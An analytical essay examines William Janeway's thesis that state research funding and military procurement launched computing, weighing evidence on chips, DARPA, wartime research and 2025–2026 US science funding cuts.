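# William Janeway on the state's role in funding computing and AI

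## Who Janeway is and how he explains innovation

William H. Janeway (born 1943) is an American economist and venture capitalist, an investor who buys stakes in young companies hoping a few will grow very large. He argues that railroads, electricity, computers and the internet spread through the economy because someone paid for them before anyone knew what they would earn. The money usually came from a government with a political goal, from speculators, or from one and then the other. He gives most of the credit for computing to the US Department of Defense, which funded the research and then bought silicon devices that were still too expensive and unreliable for commercial customers.

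Janeway went to work on Wall Street in 1970, completed a Cambridge doctorate in economics the following year, and in 1988 joined the private-equity firm Warburg Pincus as head of its technology investing. He later returned to Cambridge to teach. As an investor, he profited from the public programs he praises. Warburg Pincus put about $50 million into the software company BEA Systems and took out about $6.5 billion. He acknowledges the debt in his main book, *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, where he writes that the American state built the platforms on which he and his fellow venture capitalists "danced". His argument deserves some suspicion, because venture capitalists gain when taxpayers fund the expensive early decades of a technology. But crediting Silicon Valley alone would flatter him more, and he is willing to talk about his industry's unimpressive returns. In a March 2013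 talk at the Carnegie Council, a New York non-profit, he reported that the median fund in a sample of better-than-average venture funds had earned the same return as the NASDAQ stock index.

Janeway wrote the first edition of the book, published in 2012 and subtitled *Markets, Speculation and the State*, because he worried that a generation of attacks on government had left the American state unable to act in the economy. The revised edition of 2018 is gloomier about what the state's successes had led to. The first edition had a chapter called "Tolerating waste". According to the contents list on his website, *Inside the Book*, the revised edition instead has one on the digital revolution and the state, followed by a conclusion on the "dark side" of his model. In Project Syndicate's interview *William H. Janeway Says More…* (2023), he said that the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first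 election had prompted the revision. He added that a further edition would have to cover Joe Biden's success in restoring the state as a positive force, "at least through 2024".

### The three-player model

Janeway's parents belonged to the circle of intellectuals around the New Deal. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The State and the Innovation Economy* (2013), he says he grew up with the idea that a society contains two kinds of power. Power in markets depends on how much money a person has, while in politics each person has, at least nominally, one vote. People who lose in one arena look for redress in the other. For example, a manufacturer who cannot match foreign prices asks for a tariff, and workers with little political influence form a union. Reading Fernand Braudel, the French historian of capitalism, persuaded Janeway to add finance as a third player.

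Janeway defines the three players in his model broadly. The state is whoever has enough coercive authority to set the rules for everyone else, though economic interests are always trying to capture it. The market economy consists of the institutions through which people produce and exchange goods, and its virtues are regularity and predictability. The third player is finance, made up of opportunists who hold cash they can move quickly and look for places where the settled order is about to break down. In his three-player model, these three have produced the big technological changes of the last 250 years without any common plan.

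In Janeway's account, state funding of innovation begins with a mission, a political goal that justifies public spending without a calculation of economic return. In his Carnegie Council talk, he lists three that have worked in America: national development, national security and the conquest of disease. A mission allows the state to pay for research whose uses nobody can predict. His favorite example is a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, which supported two Stanford graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Their work became the ranking algorithm behind Google, and no one assessing the grant could have counted Google among its expected benefits.

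Research alone does not get a technology into use. Janeway separates two risks that economists tend to run together: technical risk, that the technology will not work, and market risk, that it will work but nobody will pay enough for it. In an essay in the Taipei Times (2023), he complains that the leading academic models of innovation deal only with technical risk because they assume that customers are already waiting. The state can address market risk through procurement, buying a new product early at a price and a level of reliability that no business would accept. These orders let the supplier move down the learning curve, meaning that its unit costs fall and its reliability rises as it makes more of the product, until the product is good and cheap enough for ordinary buyers. Janeway finds the same pattern long before computers. Drawing on the historian Priya Satia, he points to the British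 Army, whose annual demand for firearms rose from about 10,000 to millions between 1688 and 1815, and whose orders pushed Birmingham's gunmakers into ever finer divisions of labor.

Biotechnology, an industry without market risk, convinced Janeway that this risk matters so much. Venture capitalists have put tens of billions of dollars into biotechnology, although a drug often takes longer to reach patients than the 10 to 12 years that a venture fund lasts. They can do so because stock market investors will buy the companies from them early. Janeway argues that those investors are willing because they can estimate a drug's revenue on the day the research starts, which nobody could do for a new kind of software. The number of patients is known, an insurer or the government will pay, and a high price barely reduces demand.

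The comparison is clever, but it proves less than he wants. Biotechnology also had decades of public research behind it, which Janeway himself uses elsewhere to explain why about 80 percent of American venture money since 1980 has gone into two sectors, information technology and biomedicine. So we cannot tell from this case how much of the investors' willingness to take risks came from guaranteed demand and how much from publicly funded science. Companies can also overcome market risk without the state. Two of Janeway's own examples, the Singer sewing machine company and the McCormick harvester company, won their markets with advertising, distribution and customer credit, while refusing to adopt the most advanced production methods of their day.

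Speculators enter once a technology looks as though it might change everything. Canals, railroads, power grids and the internet are networks, and a network's value depends on uses that people invent only after somebody has built it. Construction of the first American railroad began in 1828, but Montgomery Ward, the mail-order retailer that Janeway regards as the railroad's "killer app", did not open until 1872. A prudent lender would not wait 44 years for a return. A speculator can sell his shares sooner to someone more excited than he is, and may make money even if the project fails. Speculation therefore leads to overbuilding on a grand scale (Janeway counts five competing trunk lines between New York and Chicago), followed by a crash.

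Janeway calls a boom a productive bubble if it leaves something useful behind after it crashes. He has two tests for this, which Janeway (2025), in *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, names "focus" and "locus". Focus is what people are buying, and whether it could raise productivity if deployed widely, as railroads could and tulip bulbs could not. Locus is who pays. If speculators hold mostly shares, they bear most of the losses themselves, but if bank credit funds the bubble, the losses also hurt lenders and the businesses that rely on them for working capital. The internet boom of the late 1990s passes both tests, although junk bonds funded a small part of it. It left behind fiber-optic cable and was followed by a fairly mild recession. The housing boom of 2004 to 2007 fails both tests. Locus is much easier to judge while a bubble is still growing, because debts appear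 on balance sheets. Judging focus is partly a guess about whether an asset will turn out to be productive, and on Janeway's own view of uncertainty, nobody can make that guess with confidence.

The resulting changes in the market economy then affect politics. Living standards rise on average, but some firms and workers lose business or jobs and turn to politics for relief, while the winners use their new wealth to protect their position. The state also has to keep the economy going after the crash. Janeway thinks it did this badly in the digital case. Governments had sponsored computing and networks, which then helped spread supply chains around the world, automate jobs and feed the financial excesses that ended in 2008, but governments did too little for the people who were harmed. He sees Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory partly as protests by those people. The model is therefore a loop,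 in which a technological revolution can turn voters against the state that funded its beginnings and leave the state less able to fund the next one.

This theory is too loose to predict which missions will yield useful technology or how long the gap between research and speculation will be. Janeway stresses how little anyone can foresee, so he would probably not want it to make such predictions. It is more useful as a guide for studying who paid at each stage and why they were willing to.

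### Why somebody has to waste money

The standard way to judge an investment is to estimate the cash it will bring in each year, discount the later years, and compare the total with the cost. Janeway accepts this method for a new supermarket, but he says that at the technological frontier investors have no numbers to put in the formula. He draws on John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 distinguished things that are improbable from things for which there is no basis for any probability, like the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. An investor who insists on numbers will fund only projects whose outcomes people can already quantify. This is the reasoning behind the slogan "efficiency is the enemy of innovation," which Janeway repeated on a 2018 podcast that the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk transcribed in *Bill Janeway has an interesting story on technological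 revolutions*.

If nobody can pick the good projects in advance, someone has to pay for many bad ones. Janeway calls the cost of these "Schumpeterian waste", after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described capitalism as "creative destruction". It includes research programs that lead nowhere, inventions without a use, and companies that fail. He contrasts it with "Keynesian waste", the idle workers and machines of a slump, and thinks that governments devoted to efficiency spend too little on experiments and tolerate unemployment too readily. The two kinds of waste are connected, since firms take fewer risks in a depressed economy, and people who lose their jobs to a new technology find other work faster when jobs are plentiful.

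Janeway's argument requires a funder that nobody can force to show a return, but that funder doesn't have to be the state. His own history includes several private ones. The Duke of Devonshire paid for Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory. AT&T, IBM and Xerox spent monopoly profits on research laboratories when, according to textbook economics, they should have cut prices or paid dividends. Janeway says the state became indispensable in America as competition and deregulation eroded those monopolies. That claim is about one period, and the state could cease to be indispensable if large private fortunes or new monopolies funded such research again.

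Janeway shows convincingly that a strict test of returns would have blocked some very valuable spending, but he does not offer another test for telling unavoidable waste from avoidable waste. While they are happening, the failures a funder should tolerate look a lot like the ones it should stop.

### Missions and market failure

Economists usually justify public research as a remedy for market failure, in which private markets supply too little of something useful because the investor cannot capture the benefit. Basic science is the textbook example. A company that pays for a discovery in physics cannot stop its competitors from using it, so companies fund too little physics, and economists argue that the government should make up the difference.

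Janeway accepts the theory of market failure but thinks it is too weak a case for public investment. He told the Breakthrough Institute that market failure "can get you $4 billion a year" for the NSF's basic research, but not the Interstate Highway System, which he says required a "transcendent political vision" and for which nobody did a cost-benefit analysis. He also objects in principle. In his chapter *The failure of market failure* (2012), he takes up the British economist John Kay's point that justifying public action as the repair of a market failure concedes that markets would normally produce the best result by themselves. Kay's example is Britain's National Health Service, which he says rests on compassion and solidarity, motives that do not reduce to individual gain.

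Janeway's practical complaint is persuasive as a description of how legislatures behave, but highways and laboratories are an odd comparison because highways cost more than research grants, whatever the reason for funding them. The National Institutes of Health is a closer comparison for the NSF because it also funds research. Its mission is disease and its budget is far larger, which also supports Janeway's argument.

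But a reason can win votes without being a good one, as Janeway's highway example shows. The highway program acquired "defense" in its title, and its bridges had to be high enough for a missile carrier to pass underneath. Janeway does not believe that building to this standard across the empty West had much to do with deterring the Soviets. He calls it "a rationalization of economic investment", which means the defense mission was partly a pretext, though it did win votes.

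A pretext that gets a good project past the accountants can also get a useless one past them. The economist Christopher Boudreaux makes this objection in *Mission Impossible* (2026) against Mariana Mazzucato, who wants governments to act as entrepreneurs, and it applies to Janeway with little change. Boudreaux's main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France spent 14 years and more than $2 billion developing. It flew well but never made a profit for either government. He also cites the Apollo moon landings, an engineering triumph for which, he says, nobody tried to weigh costs against benefits. Janeway cites Apollo too, approvingly, as something America did "because we had to beat the Russians". Both accept the same facts, but Janeway thinks the project was possible because nobody did the calculation, while Boudreaux thinks that omission was the mistake.

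Janeway's best reply would be that Cold War agencies bought components as well as showpiece projects, and that other customers later wanted the components. Concorde had no such second market. The difference is real, but people can see it only afterwards.

A milder version of the worry comes from inside the defense world. Acquisition Talk, whose author had heard the podcast but not read the book, doubts that a government can keep making far-sighted bets for long. It argues that officials have no profits to point to, so they protect themselves from charges of waste with paperwork and numerical justifications, and do so more as budgets grow. Janeway has seen this happen too, and in 2013 he complained about STAR METRICS, a program Congress had imposed on the science agencies to measure what their grants had produced. He answers that a strong enough mission holds off the auditors. That may be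 true for as long as voters believe in the mission.

Janeway is frank that state money attracts the wrong people. Asked about procurement by the Breakthrough Institute, he volunteered that the state "can also encourage rent seeking", which is economists' term for getting rich through political favors instead of producing anything. His example was the federal land given to the western railroads. He himself raised the question of whether that was corruption, but when the interviewer put it back to him, he moved on to why economists had undervalued the railroads. He was blunter at the Carnegie Council the same year, saying that the government took 9 percent of the landmass of what became the lower 48 states and gave it to "the corrupt promoters of the transcontinental railroad". He plainly thinks the railroad was worth it, but he also thinks corruption has political consequences. He told the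 same audience that the graft around America's early turnpikes and canals helped drive the federal government out of most such work for decades.

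## How public money built computing, in Janeway's account

Janeway's argument relies on computing more than on any other case. He described its military origins in a 2022 Project Syndicate review of *The Power Law*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's history of venture capital. He mainly complains that Mallaby starts the story too late. For the earlier years, Janeway relies on the historian Christophe Lécuyer, whose book *Making Silicon Valley* follows the region's electronics firms from 1930 to 1970.

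### Silicon against germanium

A transistor is a small switch or amplifier made from a semiconductor, a material whose electrical behavior engineers can control by adding impurities. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented it in 1947. For the next decade the usual material was germanium, because electrons move through it more easily than through silicon and it was easier to purify. But germanium devices tended to fail at high temperatures. In the late 1950s the Air Force was replacing the analog electronics in its aircraft, which depended on fragile vacuum tubes and moving parts, with digital equipment that had to survive heat. Janeway quotes Lécuyer, who writes that the Air Force "insisted that avionics firms employ silicon transistors as much as possible". Janeway says this is why Silicon Valley is named for silicon rather than germanium.

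Lécuyer's other work supports the story. Lécuyer and Brock (2006), in *The Materiality of Microelectronics*, date the Defense Department's push for silicon to the mid-1950s and give reliability as a second reason for it. The first big winner was Texas Instruments, which put a silicon transistor into production in 1954, announced it at a conference on airborne electronics, and had a near monopoly until 1958.

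Silicon would probably have replaced germanium eventually without the Air Force. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, calls the military a major source of demand for silicon, but reports that silicon devices did not overtake germanium ones in production until 1966. By then silicon had the further advantage of readily forming the oxide layers that chipmakers need. The military contributed by buying silicon during the years when most civilian buyers had little reason to prefer it.

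Janeway overreaches when he writes that the Defense Department "exclusively sponsored" the materials research behind silicon. In Lécuyer and Brock's account, much of the crucial work on growing crystals came from Gordon Teal, a Bell Labs chemist whose superiors at first brushed him off, and then from Texas Instruments, which hired him. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) traces the transistor to AT&T's search for something better than telephone relays. Publicly funded wartime radar research laid the groundwork, and the military later supported Bell Labs' transistor work, but AT&T, a private monopoly, paid for much of the science.

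### The first customer for chips

The history of the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, is better evidence for Janeway. The armed services badly wanted smaller electronics and funded several approaches. The Army spent $26 million on "micromodules" between 1957 and 1963, while the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics". Slomovic points out that the integrated circuit did not fit any of these programs. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the government was interested, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture it. Mowery compares the prospect of military orders to a prize that induced Texas Instruments to spend its own money.

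Civilian customers hesitated to adopt integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using them in its new 360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and shortly afterwards the Air Force did the same for the Minuteman II missile. The government picked the right technology as a buyer after backing the wrong research, which fits Janeway's complaint that people neglect procurement.

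History of Computer Communications reprints a scholarly series on what happened next:

| Year | Integrated circuits bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

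These figures cover all federal buyers, including NASA, so the military share was lower. The middle years are also uncertain, since another series in Mowery's chapter puts the government's share in 1965 at 55 percent. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, say military and space programs took only about half of American integrated circuits in the early 1960s, but that is closer to the federal share of all semiconductors, which peaked at 48 percent in 1960. In the series above, the federal government bought nearly all American integrated circuits for three years, and it spent only about $111 million on them from 1962 to 1965.

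Early orders matter so much because of the shape of the learning curve. Mowery cites an estimate that production costs for early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At those rates, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in output, would cut the unit cost to between 3 and 11 percent of the original. The first few doublings need only small orders, so the earliest buyers can bring costs down a lot for little money.

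Any customer's orders would have had this effect on costs, but the Pentagon also bought in an unusual way. Mowery reports that European defense ministries mostly favored their established suppliers, while the American services gave large contracts to newcomers. The services also required a "second source", meaning that a supplier had to share its design and know-how with another American firm that could make an identical part. This spread knowledge through the industry and kept competition fierce. So did a 1956 antitrust settlement that led AT&T to license its transistor patents to anyone at nominal rates. The settlement was a decisive act by the state, but it involved no public investment, so it does not fit easily into an account of public funding.

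### McNamara's squeeze

In 1961 Robert McNamara left Ford to run the Defense Department, where he began cutting costs and making contractors compete. Lécuyer calls the result the "McNamara depression" and treats it as a turning point because it forced electronics firms to look for civilian customers. Military sales fell from 90 percent of Varian Associates' revenue in 1959 to 40 percent eight years later. Fairchild learned "forward pricing", which meant quoting prices below its current costs and expecting larger volumes to lower those costs in time to preserve its profit margin.

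*From tubes to chips*, the economist Kenneth Flamm's review of Lécuyer's book in Issues in Science and Technology (2006), adds a less noble motive for forward pricing. Fairchild had been slow to sell integrated circuits, and some of its staff had left to found a competitor, Signetics. In 1964 Fairchild began selling versions of Signetics' designs at half the price. It wanted to enlarge the commercial market, but also to hurt Signetics and warn other employees against leaving, and it succeeded at both.

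This episode fits poorly with Janeway's slogan that efficiency is the enemy of innovation, because McNamara's cost-cutting helped turn a military supplier into a commercial industry. McNamara was trying to save money, and there is no sign that he timed his cuts to suit the chipmakers, which weakens the obvious reconciliation, that a government should be generous early and strict later. Fairchild's pricing also shows a private company paying for its own progress down the learning curve. Janeway would answer that Fairchild could take that gamble only because military work had already taught the industry how to manufacture. He may be right, but Lécuyer's book can't be used to settle how much the military work mattered because, as Flamm complains, it lacks figures on the size of the military contracts at each firm. Varian's numbers show how far the region depended on the Pentagon, but they are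 weak evidence about silicon, since the company had grown up making vacuum tubes and diversified into television transmission equipment and scientific instruments.

### Universities, DARPA and the internet

The research side of Janeway's history begins with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which managed American research contracts during the Second World War. In Project Syndicate's *Crippling America's Innovation Economy* (2025), he argues that the crucial decision was to send much of the money through universities instead of keeping it all in government laboratories. The NSF followed in 1950. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress paid for a large expansion of graduate schools.

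Janeway takes most of this from other scholars, including the silicon story, which comes from Lécuyer, but he knows the handover from universities to investors first-hand. In 1980 he negotiated the first agreement in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accepted shares in a startup in exchange for an invention from its laboratory, a process he remembers as painful.

Mowery gives figures for computing that Janeway's essays lack. Federal money covered 59 percent of computer research and development at seven leading companies, including IBM, between 1949 and 1959. When IBM committed to full-scale development of its 650 computer, it expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the government. It eventually sold 1,800. The SAGE air-defense project bought more than fifty large IBM computers and trained hundreds of programmers, many of whom moved on to civilian work. The federal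 government also paid for roughly three quarters of university research in mathematics and computer science during the 1970s and 1980s. The number of North American departments granting doctorates in computer science rose from 6 in 1965 to 148 in 1995.

Much of the Defense Department's reputation for farsighted research rests on DARPA, its advanced research agency, which has only about a hundred staff and uses other people's laboratories. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* draws on about fifty interviews about the work of DARPA's microelectronics office to describe what its program managers do. In the 1990s, a manager would ask the armed services what they needed, bring leading scientists together to suggest solutions, and then look for researchers already working on something promising. One manager recalled a professor who showed him two data points on how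 adding germanium changed silicon's electronic properties. The manager told him that two points were not enough for a program. The professor faxed him a third the next day, and the manager sent a small grant. He also gave about $2 million to an IBM researcher working on the same idea.

DARPA then made its grant holders present their work to each other, so rivals shared things they would normally have kept to themselves. Its approval also helped persuade companies to invest. One manager described DARPA's grant as "the validation for IBM to spend their own money". After that, the agency left industry to develop the technology further, and silicon-germanium later entered mainstream chip production. But Fuchs chose to study technologies that had succeeded or looked important, and some of the witnesses were vouching for their own judgment. DARPA has not always worked this way. George Heilmeier,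 its director from 1975, demanded milestones and deliverables, and under Tony Tether, who took over in 2001, the share of funding going to university researchers fell by nearly half.

DARPA's most famous product is the ARPAnet, which began linking research computers in 1969. In the mid-1980s the NSF built a larger network for universities, using the same communication rules, and restricted commercial traffic on it. Private carriers took over the main routes by 1995, just as the dot-com boom was starting. Mowery describes the internet as a federal network connecting research centers that federal money had already built. This is probably the clearest example of Janeway's argument, since the government paid for more than two decades before speculators arrived in large numbers. Unlike with chips, though, the state mainly built networks and funded research, and no government order like the one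 for the Minuteman missile created the first market.

Speech recognition, a branch of AI in which Janeway invested, only partly follows the pattern. In 2013 he told the Breakthrough Institute that Nuance Communications was his "last hurrah" as a venture capitalist. The company was moving from recognizing words to working out what a speaker wanted, and he said the economic consequences were "totally unknown". Public research came first. DARPA ran a large program on speech understanding in the 1970s, and the original Nuance was a 1994 spin-off from SRI International, a research institute that did much of its work for the government. But Nuance sold largely to hospitals, phone makers and corporate call centers. There is no obvious equivalent of the Air Force buying early versions that nobody else wanted, so Nuance supports Janeway's claims about research better than his claims about procurement.

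### Measuring the effect of wartime research

Histories like these cannot show what would have happened without the money. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat tried to find out for the OSRD, whose more than 2,200 contracts cost roughly $7.4 billion in today's dollars. They matched the contracts to patents and divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They then checked whether clusters where the OSRD had funded a larger share of 1940s patents grew faster after the war.

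The OSRD favored places that were already good at research, so a simple comparison would credit it with a lead they already had. Gross and Sampat therefore compared changes over time. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Gross said that the favored places were ahead before the war but their lead had not been growing. His main example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar. Annual patenting there roughly doubled during the war, fell back to its old level, and then began a long climb while the rest of the state stayed fairly flat.

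The effects are large. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), which summarizes a July 2023 version of the study, reports that doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 30 percent more patents by 1970 and more than twice as much high-tech manufacturing employment in 1980. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* describes an earlier version with a smaller employment figure. In that version, doubling the number of OSRD patents was associated with 60 to 65 percent more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. The two versions measure slightly different things, but their results differ enough that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

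The growth came mostly in counties that were already patenting heavily in the same technologies, so the OSRD strengthened existing clusters rather than creating them from nothing. The war also brought factories and engineers to some of these places, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the research contracts. Comparing counties also doesn't show whether the country as a whole invented more, because if an engineer moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, Massachusetts gained and Ohio lost. Gross and Sampat's international comparison helps with this, since by 1970 American patenting in the OSRD's technologies was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. But those two countries had come out of the war in much worse shape.

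For Janeway, the study is good evidence that a mission can change an economy for decades. It is weaker support for the NSF because, as Sampat stresses, the OSRD paid for applied work on specific military problems. Gross and Sampat also find that the postwar growth benefited from later federal research money but did not depend on it. Janeway quotes this finding approvingly, although it could also be used to argue for cutting research budgets.

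### Mallaby's venture capitalists

In Janeway's summary, Mallaby puts investors at the center. His account begins in the 1950s, when the financier Arthur Rock helped eight engineers escape the tyrannical William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, and found Fairchild. Mallaby draws on the sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian to explain why the industry settled in California and not around Route 128, the highway that circles Boston. She found that people and ideas moved easily between Silicon Valley firms, which gave venture capitalists a steady supply of new companies. Mallaby ends by calling American venture capital a pillar of national power.

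Janeway thinks government money came first, and venture investors arrived after the riskiest period was over. When the big venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia opened in 1972, Silicon Valley already had skilled engineers and advanced factories, and military customers had paid for much of both. By then, according to Slomovic's figures, the government was buying only 12 percent of American semiconductors.

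Janeway also offers a technical explanation for the Valley's openness. Boston's computer companies each built closed systems, with their own processors and software, so an engineer who changed employers had to start again. In the 1980s, shared standards and the Unix operating system made skills portable and let startups build one part of a system without inventing the rest. California's newcomers took advantage of this, while the Boston firms stuck with their profitable old products. This explanation is better than one based on sociable engineers, but it does little to support the case for public money, because by his own account Unix came from AT&T, and the open personal computer came from IBM's decision to buy its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft.

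Mallaby has the stronger argument about location. Boston had MIT, the Radiation Laboratory and many defense contracts, and Gross and Sampat use its suburbs as their main example of what wartime money could do, yet it lost the computer industry to California. Both regions had generous public funding, so funding alone cannot explain why California won, though Saxenian's networks or Janeway's open standards might. But neither of these explains how the electronics industry arose, and on that question Janeway is much more convincing than Mallaby.

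### Computing, biomedicine and clean technology

Janeway's broadest evidence comes from comparing industries. Computing and biomedicine, the two sectors that venture capitalists favor, both received public money before venture capitalists invested. In the 2000s, Kleiner Perkins and others tried to repeat that success in clean energy and mostly failed. Janeway attributes this to new energy sources and batteries having received far less public support, both for research and through early orders.

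The pattern fits, but these are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways. A chip in a missile did something no existing product could, so the buyer would accept a high price. Electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so a new energy company has to compete on price from the start. Energy projects also tend to need far more capital than software. Any of these differences could have made the clean-technology investments fail even with generous federal support. Mowery wrote his history partly to see whether energy policy could copy the computing model, and he calls it an open question because energy technologies are more varied and many are more mature.

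Janeway also chose his successes from fields where venture capital had flourished. A fairer test would start with all the technologies that governments backed heavily and count how many led to a private industry. That sample would include Concorde and the Pentagon's attempt to regain influence over chip design in the 1980s, which Mowery says cost nearly $900 million, ran for ten years instead of six, and missed its objectives. By then commercial buyers dominated the market, and the Pentagon's share was too small to steer the industry. The early chip orders may have worked partly because the government was almost the only customer, and it can rarely stay in that position for long.

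The history of computing itself provides stronger evidence than the comparison between industries. IBM turned down integrated circuits, two public agencies bought them, and within six years private customers were buying most of the output. Public orders very likely made the chip industry develop some years earlier than it otherwise would have. The industry might still have appeared without them, since Texas Instruments had paid for the invention with its own money and would presumably have kept looking for customers.

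## Public research and the private money behind AI

In computing, private money followed public money. AI has expanded greatly at a time when a handful of technology companies can outspend the federal government on research. Janeway explains how that happened. In 2025 he thought the Trump administration was wrecking public research, and he worried that data centers might never earn back the money the companies were pouring into them.

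### From corporate laboratories to technology giants

Monopoly profits funded the old corporate laboratories, and in Janeway's account the laboratories shrank partly because managers began using the money for share buybacks, which hand cash to shareholders. In 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, ruled that a company buying back its own shares was not manipulating the market. Buybacks have grown ever since. In Arab News' *What will remain after the AI and crypto bubbles?*, a reprint of his 2025 Project Syndicate essay, Janeway puts them at $942.5 billion in 2024.

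Universities and startups filled the gap. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities ownership of inventions made with federal money, just as a professional venture capital industry was emerging to fund companies based on them. A startup would show that an invention worked, and an established firm would buy the startup and expand production. In its *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts 21,000 startups and more than 200 new drugs or vaccines from university licensing between 1996 and 2020. Janeway is not sure that this arrangement fully replaces the old laboratories, because productivity growth slowed again after a brief surge in the late 1990s.

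Biotechnology still works this way. Information technology changed again after the dot-com crash, when a few companies became rich enough to pay for research on the scale of the old monopolies. Janeway wrote in April 2025 that the five leading technology firms had spent more than $200 billion on research and development in 2022, about 25 percent more than the federal government, and that AI was their central focus.

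That comparison roughly holds. The NSF's statistics office puts federal funding at $164.5 billion that year in *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* (2025), so $200 billion would be 22 percent more. But the two sums fund different kinds of work. About two thirds of American research and development is "experimental development", which mostly means turning existing knowledge into products, and the proportion is probably higher at the technology companies. Companies now outspend the federal government overall, but it remained the largest funder of basic research, whose uses nobody can predict, in 2024, paying $58.8 billion or 40.6 percent of the total, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

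Janeway is further off in saying that buybacks were more than 50 percent higher than business investment in research and development. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that the NSF's survey total for 2024 was $765 billion, which makes buybacks only about 23 percent higher. He may have used an older and narrower figure. Hughes's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Nears $700 Billion in 2022* reports that companies spent $608 billion of their own money on research that year, and the 2024 buybacks exceed that by 55 percent.

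Even the correct figure would not prove that buybacks displaced research. Business funding of research and development was below 1 percent of GDP through the 1960s and reached 2.59 percent in 2022, growing over the same decades as buybacks. Although some famous laboratories declined, companies carried out 33 percent of American basic research in 2022, up from 14 percent in 1980.

What companies choose to study is a better reason for concern. Janeway says that the technology giants' research mainly serves their own platforms. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, a November 2025 reply to Janeway, the economist Brad DeLong says that the platform companies are spending defensively, because each believes that an inferior AI model would leave it vulnerable to its rivals. This makes them oddly good at funding what Janeway calls Schumpeterian waste, since a frightened monopolist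 does not insist on a calculated return. The funding therefore depends on how frightened the companies are and how much cash they have. AT&T's compulsory patent licensing also spread knowledge to other firms, which a large research budget does not do by itself.

### The case against the 2025 cuts

In his April 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, Janeway accused the administration of attacking both the state and the universities. He complained in most detail about a limit on "indirect costs" at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grant pays for the direct costs of a project, such as a scientist's salary, and adds a percentage for facilities that many projects share. Each university had negotiated its own percentage. In early 2025 the NIH announced a flat rate of 15 percent.

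The administration presented these payments as administrative overhead. Janeway replies that the money also pays for gene sequencers and cryogenic electron microscopes, without which much of modern biology would stop. He cites a working paper by three economists, which found that universities negotiated an average rate of 54 percent, but that caps and exclusions reduced the effective rate to 36 percent. The effective rate had not risen over time.

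On a project with $1 million in direct costs, a university with the average effective rate would receive another $360,000, not the $540,000 its negotiated rate implies. The cap would cut this to $150,000, reducing total funding for the project from $1.36 million to $1.15 million, or about 15 percent. The university would have to find the difference or do less research. The NIH itself estimated that universities would lose $4 billion.

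The economists also found that the institutions whose research was linked to the most commercially valuable patents would lose the most. Every institution directly responsible for patents on multiple drugs since 2005 had an indirect rate at least twice the cap. This weakens the argument that the cap would trim waste. But the finding doesn't show how many drugs the country would lose, and the economists say they cannot estimate the cap's causal effect. Some universities might cover the loss from their endowments.

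Janeway also describes a weakness in the arrangement he admires. Sending federal money through universities protected research from military managers but left it exposed to a hostile president. The administration cancelled $400 million in grants to Columbia University, then offered to negotiate if the university first took steps against antisemitism. Janeway quotes Christopher Eisgruber, the president of Princeton, who points out that universities had always run this risk. A government that funds much of a university's research can use the money to influence its teaching and hiring, and for decades only political restraint had prevented this.

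### What the courts and Congress did

The courts and Congress blocked much of the plan. A federal judge permanently blocked the NIH cap in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026. For the 2026 budget, the administration asked Congress to cut the NIH from about $48 billion to about $27 billion. Congress gave the agency $47.49 billion, according to ITIF, and also rejected a proposal to cut the NSF by more than half.

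The administration did more damage without Congress. The Association of American Universities describes the damage in *We're in a Race with China*, though it is suing over indirect costs and so is hardly neutral. Officials cancelled nearly $4 billion in NIH grants and reportedly $1 billion at the NSF, sometimes halfway through a project. Staff cuts and centralized decisions then slowed new awards. By the end of the fiscal year, the NIH had nearly caught up in dollars, but the money went to fewer researchers, and the NSF made 25 percent fewer grants than in 2024.

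In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would let agencies end a grant whenever that served the agency's interest. ITIF objects that researchers would have no right of appeal. The rule would also replace most grants that pay a fixed amount at agreed milestones with reimbursement of itemized expenses. The rule may matter more to Janeway's argument than the size of the budget. He wants a funder that can wait decades for a result, and a scientist whose grant might disappear next year has good reason to pick a safe project.

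The 2027 budget request again proposed cuts, taking 12 percent from the NIH and leaving the NSF with about $3.9 billion. ITIF puts the NSF cut at 54 percent, but a drop from its base of $7.2 billion to $3.9 billion is about 46 percent. Against the $9 billion annual budget that AAU gives, the cut would be about 57 percent.

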